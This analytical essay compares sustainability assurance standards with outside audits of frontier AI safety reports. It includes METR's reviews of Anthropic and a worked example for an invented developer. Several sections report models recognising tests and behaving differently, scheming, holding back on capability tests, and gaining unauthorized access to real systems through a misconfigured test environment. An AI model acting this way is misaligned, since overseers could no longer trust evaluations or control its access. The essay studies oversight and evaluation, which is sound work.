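Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

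This order is awkward because ISSA 5000 requires an assurer to evaluate the criteria before accepting the work, but a company could meet both deadlines by contracting an auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The company also writes those standards, so an assurer couldn't presume that they are suitable. Still, the early deadline allows an auditor who arrives in December to object to a vague standard before the company adopts it.

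| | Outside review | Level of assurance | Criteria for the review | Reviewer's qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers disclose how they use third parties | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Not specified | Rules on how to test models rigorously | Risk expertise, testing experience, information security |
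| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls work | Not specified | Possibly the companies' own minimum standards | Independence |

Some developers have their own rules for outside review. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework required an independent review of a risk report if Anthropic considered the report "significantly redacted" and the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar. In version 3.2, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request reviews and approve the reviewers. Outsiders reviewed parts of the August risk report, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review when the report came out.

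Legislators are still considering stronger rules. In April 2026, Virginia ordered a study on whether independent organisations could verify AI models, with a report due by 1 November. Several other states were discussing similar proposals.

### Checking compliance with a safety framework

The Centre for the Governance of AI published a narrower idea in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. An independent party would assess whether a developer is keeping to its own framework. The proposal offers a range of answers to six practical questions:

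- who does the review
- what information the reviewer uses
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
- what the public learns
- how the findings affect development and deployment
- when the review happens

For each of the six questions, the proposal suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach, so a developer could start with the minimalist approach on all six or go further only on the questions where it is ready to.

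Much of this work would concern past facts. If a framework promises to test before every release whether the model can help with biological weapons, the reviewer can compare the dates of the test and the release. It is harder to decide whether the developer kept a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. A developer that expects a review therefore has a reason to prefer vague promises, which are difficult to break. An assurer working under ISSA 5000 would have to reject criteria that vague, but an ordinary compliance reviewer might accept them.

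A compliance review is also about the developer's conduct, whereas ISSA 5000 covers conclusions on reported information. To turn the review into an attestation, the developer could publish a statement that it followed its framework during the year, listing any exceptions, and the assurer could check it. The advantage is that management would have to commit itself first.

According to the proposal, reviews cost money, expose secrets and can damage a developer's reputation. Borrowing practices from other industries can reduce these problems. I wouldn't want to reduce the reputational risk too far, since outsiders would learn very little from a review that could never embarrass the developer.

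### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader system, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses internally and hasn't released.

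The authors define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
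| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The AALs differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust. Accountants define limited and reasonable assurance by the risk of a wrong conclusion, and expect the same access to evidence for both. An auditor can give limited assurance after doing little testing because the client wants a cheaper engagement. If the auditor does little testing because the client withholds files, accountants call this a limitation of scope, and the auditor may be unable to give a clean conclusion at all. A reader who knows the accounting terms could therefore mistake a low AAL for ordinary limited assurance when the auditor lacked evidence that an accountant would insist on.

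The two scales can also diverge in the other direction. If a developer reports that it ran 40 tests before a release, an auditor with only the test logs and some independent evidence that they are genuine might reach a positive conclusion on that one claim, even if its overall access is no better than AAL-1. With far more access, the auditor might still be unable to give even limited assurance on the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", because no suitable criteria exist for "sufficient".

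AAL-4 is a stricter standard than reasonable assurance. Financial auditors plan for fraud but don't promise to rule it out, since managers can forge documents and collude. To rule out deception about an AI model, an auditor might need to confirm that the company has no undisclosed models or computers. The paper calls for immediate investment in research and early pilots to make audits at the two highest levels feasible.

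Under the proposal, an auditor might see a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and might interview staff. For the most sensitive material, part of the audit team could work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise information that the auditor is not allowed to see directly.

The paper also proposes that audit conclusions expire. A conclusion about last year's emissions stays relevant because those emissions can't change, but a developer can alter a model or its safeguards a week after the audit. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. They would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitor fast-changing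 systems continuously.

#### Independence and payment

Brundage and colleagues are uneasy about audits that the audited company pays for. They call for urgent work on other payment models, which they discuss in an appendix. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, that standard contract terms make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund public assessments of audit quality. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

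In Gujarat, central payment worked as part of a package that also included random assignment and repeat measurements. The quality assessments could replace the repeat measurements if they involved redoing some of the audit work. Disclosure and waiting periods are weaker, because an auditor can disclose that it depends on a client and still depend on it.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and could gain a lot of work from compulsory audits. They also know better than most people what developers currently refuse to show.

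### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports. The most informative review for comparison with assurance covers the February 2026 report. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, mainly because Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers.

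METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the evidence and access its reviewers had. Anthropic gave them an internal review of the report, the questions from its staff survey and some results from its monitoring for faster research. They could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. They received only summaries of some of the evidence, including Anthropic's follow-up conversations with survey participants.

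METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. The reviewers relied on their own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. They rated five of the report's claims separately, agreeing with four. They were uncertain about the other, that a lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. They pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction.

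METR was most critical of the staff survey. Employees estimated the probability that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, but the lowest option was "<50%". An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1 percent, so the replies couldn't support a conclusion of "very low". Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results toward lower risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

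The reviewers also found an ordinary misstatement in Anthropic's claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of the 16 had initially given other answers, and one of those five still hadn't directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then removed that issue from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR published both versions, so readers can see the error and the expected correction. Sustainability assurers also get companies to fix errors, but people outside the engagement usually don't learn what the errors were.

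An accountant would have trouble fitting METR's overall finding into one of the standard conclusions. METR's view would support a clean conclusion if the criteria required the claim about risk to be correct, but the conclusion would have to be qualified or adverse if they required the report to contain adequate evidence for the claim. METR had no such criteria to follow, so it could explain both views. This was more useful to readers, but findings in this form would be hard to compare across developers.

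#### Timing and control over publication

METR started its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, nine weeks later. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a review this long takes up more than half the time between releases. By May, Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and a general right to veto the review, but used neither. If a developer can veto reviews, the public might see only those it finds acceptable. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto easy to notice, and METR wanted later agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

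#### Earlier and later reviews

The first of these exercises, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In the same period, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

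In both reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on the model's uneventful public release. That is legitimate evidence, and ISSA 5000 similarly lets assurers use events up to the date of their report. But there is no such evidence for a model that nobody outside the company has used, and a reader who wants to know whether a release will be safe needs the review before the release.

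Reviews of the August 2026 report varied widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, and again did neither.

The section on automated research got far more attention. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considers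 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

One dispute was over the wording of Anthropic's public report, which put the speed-up of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both wordings are accurate for 1.97. Sustainability assurers face the same problem, since ISSA 5000 requires them to consider whether the tone of a description is misleading as well as whether the number is right. In Anthropic's case, only someone with the private version could have raised it.

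The public can't see most of the evidence for METR's wider findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe some of the redacted material.

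Confidential evidence is normal in assurance. Shareholders, for example, never see the invoices an auditor checked. But a regulator can usually inspect a financial auditor's files, and the auditor follows a public standard that limits how it reaches its conclusion. METR's readers have to rely on its reputation and its candour about the redactions. An inspector with access to the unredacted file could reduce that reliance without publishing secrets.

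Outside reviewers have gained more access since the early reviews. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It expects evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions.

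### Whether AI needs its own assurance standards

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that the assurance profession already has the structure AI needs. ISAE 3000, the older general standard on which much of ISSA 5000 builds, applies to almost any subject and sets rules for independence, evidence, levels of assurance and the form of the conclusion. Brown worries that AI specialists will spend years reinventing these rules and end up with weaker ones. Brown writes for BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems and would benefit if its existing methods became the norm.

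Brown's best evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms. The Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Large accounting firms were able to answer procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any criteria for doing so, and each firm had to develop some of its own. The audits therefore support Brown's view of the structure, but two platforms that received the same audit conclusion may have been judged against different criteria.

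Brown accepts that this is a serious gap and names two others: few people know both assurance and AI testing well, and assurers need guidance on systems that give different answers to the same question.

Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests. An auditor tries 500, expects about 5 to get through, and counts 8. If the 99 percent figure is right, a result at least that bad still happens about 13 percent of the time, so the auditor can't conclude that the figure is wrong. But 80 failures in 5,000 requests would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The auditor can use statistics to decide how many requests to test, but not which ones. If an attacker discovers a new phrasing that nearly always works, the 99 percent figure would still be accurate for the auditor's list but would no longer describe the actual danger.

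Brundage and colleagues also want to borrow from established auditing, but they would add their own assurance levels, accreditation and oversight body. They would let auditors define criteria and measurements instead of only checking the company's chosen approach. This gives up some of the discipline of an attestation, in which the company commits to a claim before anyone tests it. But it also stops a developer from choosing an easy test, which is a danger while no recognised body has set harder ones.

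The case for reusing existing standards is stronger for some parts of a developer's work than for others. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three groups. Governance audits examine matters such as who can stop a release, and can use established methods. Audits of systems such as access controls and monitoring can draw on ordinary security auditing. Audits of a model's behaviour need scarce specialists, and their results go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new techniques. An accountant could start on governance audits with little new guidance, while a new standard would have to be justified mainly by its usefulness for auditing model behaviour.

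In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that either approach is ready for the risk of losing control of AI. Developers don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra considers verification a valuable role for outsiders but thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it, and wants developers to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can work out the standards.

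Brown and Cotra disagree less than their titles suggest. ISAE 3000 and ISSA 5000 both require suitable criteria, and an assurer who applied this requirement strictly would have to decline to give assurance on many of the claims that worry Cotra. The existing standards could then work well for a developer's records, controls and test results, but an honest assurer would say that nobody can yet give assurance on whether a model might seek control.

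## A worked assurance engagement on an AI safety report

The following engagement is an illustration. Its developer, Tarn AI, and its model, Tarn 4, are invented. Tarn has published a safety report that makes four claims:

- (a) Tarn ran the listed tests on the released model.
- (b) The model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is below the danger threshold.
- (c) The model gives no significant help to someone trying to build a biological weapon.
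- (d) Tarn's safeguards will keep the risk low while people use the model.

The claims are simpler and bolder versions of statements in two real Anthropic documents: the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the February 2026 risk report.

The assurer uses the method of ISSA 5000, although a real assurer would probably work under the general standard, ISAE 3000. The criteria come from Tarn's own safety framework, so the assurer must first evaluate whether they are suitable.

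| Claim | Limited assurance | Added for reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Tests on the released model | Ask which version took each test; compare the report's list with the test plan | Match the released version with the one in the logs; look for runs missing from the report; inspect the settings of the test environment |
| (b) Score below the threshold | Ask how Tarn chose and graded the questions; check the arithmetic | Regrade a sample of answers; rerun the test; calculate the margin of error |
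| (c) No significant help | Read the plan for Tarn's trial with human participants; compare the results with those for earlier models | Trace the ratings to the original forms; check how Tarn assigned people to groups; have other experts regrade a sample |
| (d) Safeguards will keep risk low | Ask about the main assumptions; read the results of safeguard tests; check that the report discloses known weaknesses | Compare traffic records with filter logs; test the controls over exemptions; challenge the assumptions with outside evidence |

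A late change to ISSA 5000 widened the gap between limited and reasonable assurance. According to XRB, New Zealand's accounting standard setter, only reasonable assurance requires the assurer to consider detailed testing of every material disclosure, however low the assessed risk. In a limited engagement, an assurer that saw little risk of error in Tarn's test score might never check the logs, even though the score is one of the most important numbers in the report.

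### Claim (a): tests on the released model

The criterion has to define "the released model", which is difficult. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards. On most interfaces, when Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Tarn's framework could define the released model as a specific combination of weights, settings and safeguards.

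With that definition, the assurer has good evidence. Computers record which version ran, when, and with what result, and the assurer can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one of the released weights. The assurer can therefore give a positive conclusion that Tarn ran the listed tests on the released version.

This kind of check can find errors. In its summary of findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several biology scores come from an earlier version without safeguards. An assurer would ask Anthropic to correct the first statement, but not necessarily to run new tests. Anthropic used the earlier version because a model with safeguards often refuses dangerous requests, which makes it look less capable than it is. Tarn might find an accurate list of exceptions more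 useful than a claim that every evaluation used the final version.

Scores can also come from a different model. In the February report, Anthropic listed results from a weapons-planning trial in the column for Claude Opus 4.6, with a note that it had run the trial only on the older Claude Opus 4. An assurer would check that such notes are complete and easy to notice.

A clean conclusion on claim (a) would not establish whether the tests were any good, or even whether they ran as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured and let them reach the internet. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.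 A log showing that those tests took place would have been accurate, but to learn whether they ran as intended, the assurer would also have needed to inspect the environment's settings.

### Claim (b): a score of 18 percent against a threshold of 20

Tarn 4 answered 18 of 100 questions correctly, and Tarn's framework sets the danger threshold at 20 percent. If the criterion is the score on these 100 questions, the claim is true, and an assurer that has checked the grading can say so in positive form. But readers probably want to know how the model would do on all the questions of this kind that an attacker might ask, and the 100 questions are only a sample of those.

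The usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives

18% ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 100) = 18% ± 7.5 percentage points

or about 10.5 to 25.5 percent. The interval extends well above the threshold. If the model's true rate were exactly 20 percent, it would still score 18 or lower on such a test about 36 percent of the time.

More questions would narrow the interval, but slowly. If the score stays at 18 percent, the results are:

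| Questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5% to 25.5% |
| 400 | 14.2% to 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 15.6% to 20.4% |
| 1,420 | 16.0% to just under 20% |

Tarn therefore needs roughly 1,420 questions for the whole interval to fall below the threshold. With only 100 questions, the model would have to score 13 percent or lower. Asking the same 100 questions 15 times wouldn't help much, because it reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the chance that these questions were unusually hard.

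Tarn could argue that it only needs to rule out a rate that is too high, so it could use a one-sided interval, which would require about 1,000 questions. That is a reasonable choice, but the framework should specify it before the test. Otherwise, Tarn could pick whichever rule its model passes.

Most plants in the EU carbon market have an error limit of 5 percent. Applied to Tarn 4's score, that limit would be 0.9 percentage points, and the test would need about 7,000 questions to get its margin of error that low. The comparison is imperfect because the plants' limit excludes a meter's permitted uncertainty. But plants have to follow a method approved in advance, whereas Tarn decides for itself how long its test should be.

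#### Doubts that more questions don't remove

Sampling error is the easiest source of uncertainty to calculate, but it may not be the largest. The formula assumes that Tarn drew its questions at random from all the relevant ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, cites a review in which 27 percent of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using material that is easy to get. A test made that way could have thousands of questions and still miss the dangerous ones.

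Small changes to the test also matter. When Anthropic updated a virology test to support newer models' settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which may be right for its purposes. But for Tarn, a shift of three or four points would be larger than the gap between the score and the threshold.

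Grading is another problem. In a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, Anthropic's automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't work. Even if an assurer reproduced every grade, the grades could still be a poor measure of the danger.

The assurer's positive conclusion would therefore be that Tarn 4 answered 18 of 100 questions correctly under the stated conditions. If Tarn's report also claimed that the model's true ability is below the threshold, the assurer would have to ask for a weaker claim or qualify its conclusion. The assurer might also treat a missing margin of error as a material omission.

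Even with a much longer test, readers would not know why the threshold is 20 percent. In the February report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, above the 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The 0.6 threshold was based on the test designer's judgment, and Anthropic still considered the risk very low because of other evidence. A developer may have good reasons to consider more than a single score. But if other evidence can outweigh a score above the threshold, the developer should also tell readers what evidence could outweigh a score below it.

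### Claim (c): no significant help to an attacker

The word "significant" needs a definition, which Tarn could base on a trial in which one group plans a task with the model and another with only the internet. In one such trial, reported by Anthropic, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, give or take 13 points, and the control group scored 25 percent. Anthropic calculated that the model multiplied scores by 2.53, below its threshold of 2.8.

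The threshold corresponds to a score of 70 percent. If the 13 points are a margin of error, the result is compatible with anything from 50 to 76 percent, so the trial doesn't show that the effect was below the threshold. The control group's score is also uncertain. Anthropic had already applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4, so it wasn't relying on this result to justify leaving them off. Tarn would be relying on a result like this, because it wants to claim that its model gives no significant help.

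An assurer can check how Tarn recruited people, assigned them to groups and graded their plans, and give a positive conclusion that Tarn reported the trial properly. Establishing what the grades measure is harder. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or longer writing without improving the skill the researchers care about. The grades could also understate how much the AI helps, because a written plan covers only part of what an attacker must do. Anthropic accepts that experts disagree about the importance of practical skills that people can't easily learn from text.

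Expert ratings have similar problems. When chemistry experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and another gave it 0. An assurer can confirm that the experts gave these ratings, but not how much the model would help an attacker. It should at least check that Tarn discloses such disagreement instead of publishing only an average.

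The criterion can also change between reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to the article, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but judges that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same evidence could have supported the opposite conclusion. thezvi considers the new wording a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon. Tarn's assurer should report any such change prominently, even if the new criterion is better.

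If Tarn limits its claim to the trial, the assurer can give a negative conclusion after limited work or a positive one after more testing. The assurer can give neither if Tarn insists on claiming "no significant help" without a usable definition. A conclusion on the trial would not cover attackers with more time, different skills or better ways to question the model. Tarn might do better to admit what it doesn't know. OpenAI once announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model, and an assurer could check the basis for that statement without proving that a danger was absent.

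### Claim (d): safeguards will keep the risk low

Claim (d) is about the future, so the assurer treats it much like ABC plc's net-zero target. The framework should require Tarn to define "low", list the assumptions behind its assessment and explain what could make them wrong. Suppose that Tarn states three assumptions:

- Filters screen all public use of the model.
- Tarn fixes serious ways around the filters within two days.
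- Nobody steals the weights.

The assurer can check whether the filters currently screen everything by comparing the number of conversations that Tarn's servers handled with the number that the filters screened, as a verifier compares a power station's meter with its gas bills. This check is valuable because tests of how well a filter works can't reveal that some traffic never reached it. The Next Web reports, for example, that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off.

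The assurer can also examine how quickly Tarn fixed earlier problems, but that record only partly supports a promise about later ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives reason for caution, citing a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. For theft, the assurer can review the security controls but can't know who will attack them next month.

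After a limited engagement, the assurer could write that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that Tarn's assumptions were an unreasonable basis for its assessment or were not properly disclosed. After a reasonable engagement, it could give a positive opinion on the same two matters. In both cases, it should add that it does not conclude whether the risk will stay low. According to XRB, the IAASB added wording to ISSA 5000's assurance report to make clear that the assurer doesn't vouch for the outcome of forward-looking information.

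The conclusion does not establish that the model is safe, because the risk can be too high even when every assumption is reasonable and well disclosed. Suppose Tarn accurately discloses that its filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, each with that same independent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. The assured figure would be correct, but whether the risk is "low" would depend on how many attackers there are and how much harm one answer can do.

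Developers' risk levels also partly reflect how confident they are. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. That seems sensible. An assurer can't recalculate such a judgment, but it can check that the developer explained the change and considered the incidents it knew about.

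### Where the comparison breaks down

The engagement is useful for all four claims, but its most reliable conclusions are about records and disclosure. Five differences between AI safety and sustainability make the other conclusions harder to reach.

#### No agreed way to measure danger

A company reporting emissions from its electricity can choose between two established methods, whereas a developer reporting on dangerous capabilities chooses the questions, the tools available to the model, the grading and often the threshold. The Singapore Consensus accepts that the science of evaluating frontier models isn't fully mature.

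The deeper problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what people think it does. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars. A company can accurately count how often a human had to take over, but fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean a safer car. With emissions, by contrast, there is little doubt that tonnes of carbon dioxide are the right thing to count.

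Sustainability assurers also handle information without a settled measurement method, such as double materiality assessments, and standards can improve with use. Researchers have begun to supply material for AI safety reporting standards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies partly on whether they define what they measure, distinguish it from similar traits and rule out explanations such as memorization. Similar requirements in a reporting standard would give an assurer grounds to reject a weak test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sets out the materials outsiders need to check each main type of claim. Neither approach would produce a single correct score, so assurers would still have to make difficult judgments.

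#### A model that recognizes the test

A boiler burns the same amount of gas whether or not a verifier is watching, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

evaluation differential = behaviour in tests − behaviour in ordinary use

In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the developer claims that it schemes in no more than 10 percent of cases in ordinary use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 percent, and the claim is false even though the test result is below 10 percent.

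The same arithmetic applies to Tarn. If Tarn 4 held back when it recognized the test and would otherwise have scored 24 percent, the differential would be −6 points and its real ability would be above the threshold. Increasing the test to 1,420 questions would make Tarn's estimate more precise but would not remove the 6-point error.

Averaging results from tests and ordinary use doesn't solve this either, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in tests and never in ordinary use, while the other shows it half the time in both. If half of the data comes from each setting, both models average 50 percent, so an assurer has to measure the two settings separately.

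Their analysis also explains why assurers can more easily support a claim that a model has a dangerous capability than a claim that it lacks one, which is usually the claim developers want to make. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it noticed it was being tested, while a model that fails may have been either unable or unwilling.

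Models recognize tests often enough to matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of this recognition in about 16 percent of a test of destructive coding but in under 1 percent of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Mythos 5 persuaded itself in one of the incidents at Anthropic that a real system was a simulation.

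A model can recognize a test without acting on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between noticing a test, saying so and changing behaviour. It cites studies that link a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. An assurer who searched only for remarks such as "this looks like a test" could miss models that notice the test but don't mention it.

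Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors replay test tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use, compare the outcomes and limit the developer's claim to what the results support. This resembles the unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat, and auditors can do much of it without access to the model's internals. But some tasks exist only as tests, so the auditor may have no realistic setting for comparison. The auditor should then say that the claim can't be settled, which an accountant would call a disclaimer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a precedent, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output referred too often to being tested.

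#### Evidence that has to stay secret

Sustainability reports can omit trade secrets, but AI safety reports withhold more. If Tarn published its test questions, later models could learn the answers in training, and some of the answers could help attackers. Readers therefore can't repeat the test the claim depends on.

The assurer can see the questions on readers' behalf, but this works only if the assurer explains what it saw and what its work was for. METR did this in its findings on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic included in the system card. It disclosed that it had used one source it couldn't name, and that it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A reader could otherwise have mistaken its testing for an attestation. An AI Assurance Level could also tell readers how much access the assurer had, but they would still need to know which claims that access was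 enough to support.

#### Changes after the report

An AI product can change within weeks of its safety report. OpenAI (2026) added a note to its GPT-6 Astra system card on 22 September because it had updated some of its alignment tests. A week later, it added an appendix on always-on agents running on the same model. An assurer's conclusion on the original card wouldn't automatically cover either addition. Even a new report can be out of date. For example, Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. thezvi thinks such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now quite long.

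Tarn's assurer can limit this problem by naming the exact version, safeguards and uses that its conclusion covers. That is nearly enough for claim (a), because the tests on that version have already happened. For claim (d), Tarn would need the continuous checks or expiring conclusions that Brundage and colleagues propose. Both options cost more than a yearly engagement, and a developer that updates its product every week may find them hard to accept.

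#### Harm that nobody can correct next year

A power station's operator can make up for missing allowances later, and a company can restate a wrong figure in its next sustainability report. But if Tarn wrongly concludes that its model can't help build a weapon, correcting the report later won't undo an attack.

Sustainability failures can also cause irreversible harm, since a poisoned river may never recover. But sustainability assurance mostly covers reports on a year that has already ended, and its main purpose is to improve later decisions. A safety report often supports a decision to release a model, so the assurer's work is most useful before the release. ISSA 5000's guidance that limited assurance may not be meaningful when a wrong conclusion would have very serious consequences applies especially to claims (b) and (c). Reasonable assurance is still impossible where the criteria or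 evidence are missing, so the assurer should then refuse to give a conclusion, and the developer should not treat the refusal as permission to release.

An assurer's conclusion can come too late to prevent harm even if it is issued before release. The Claude models that reached real computer systems did so during tests that were intentionally run without the models' cyber safeguards. An engagement that begins once the developer has drafted its safety report can't prevent that kind of harm, so someone has to check the test environment before the first test starts.
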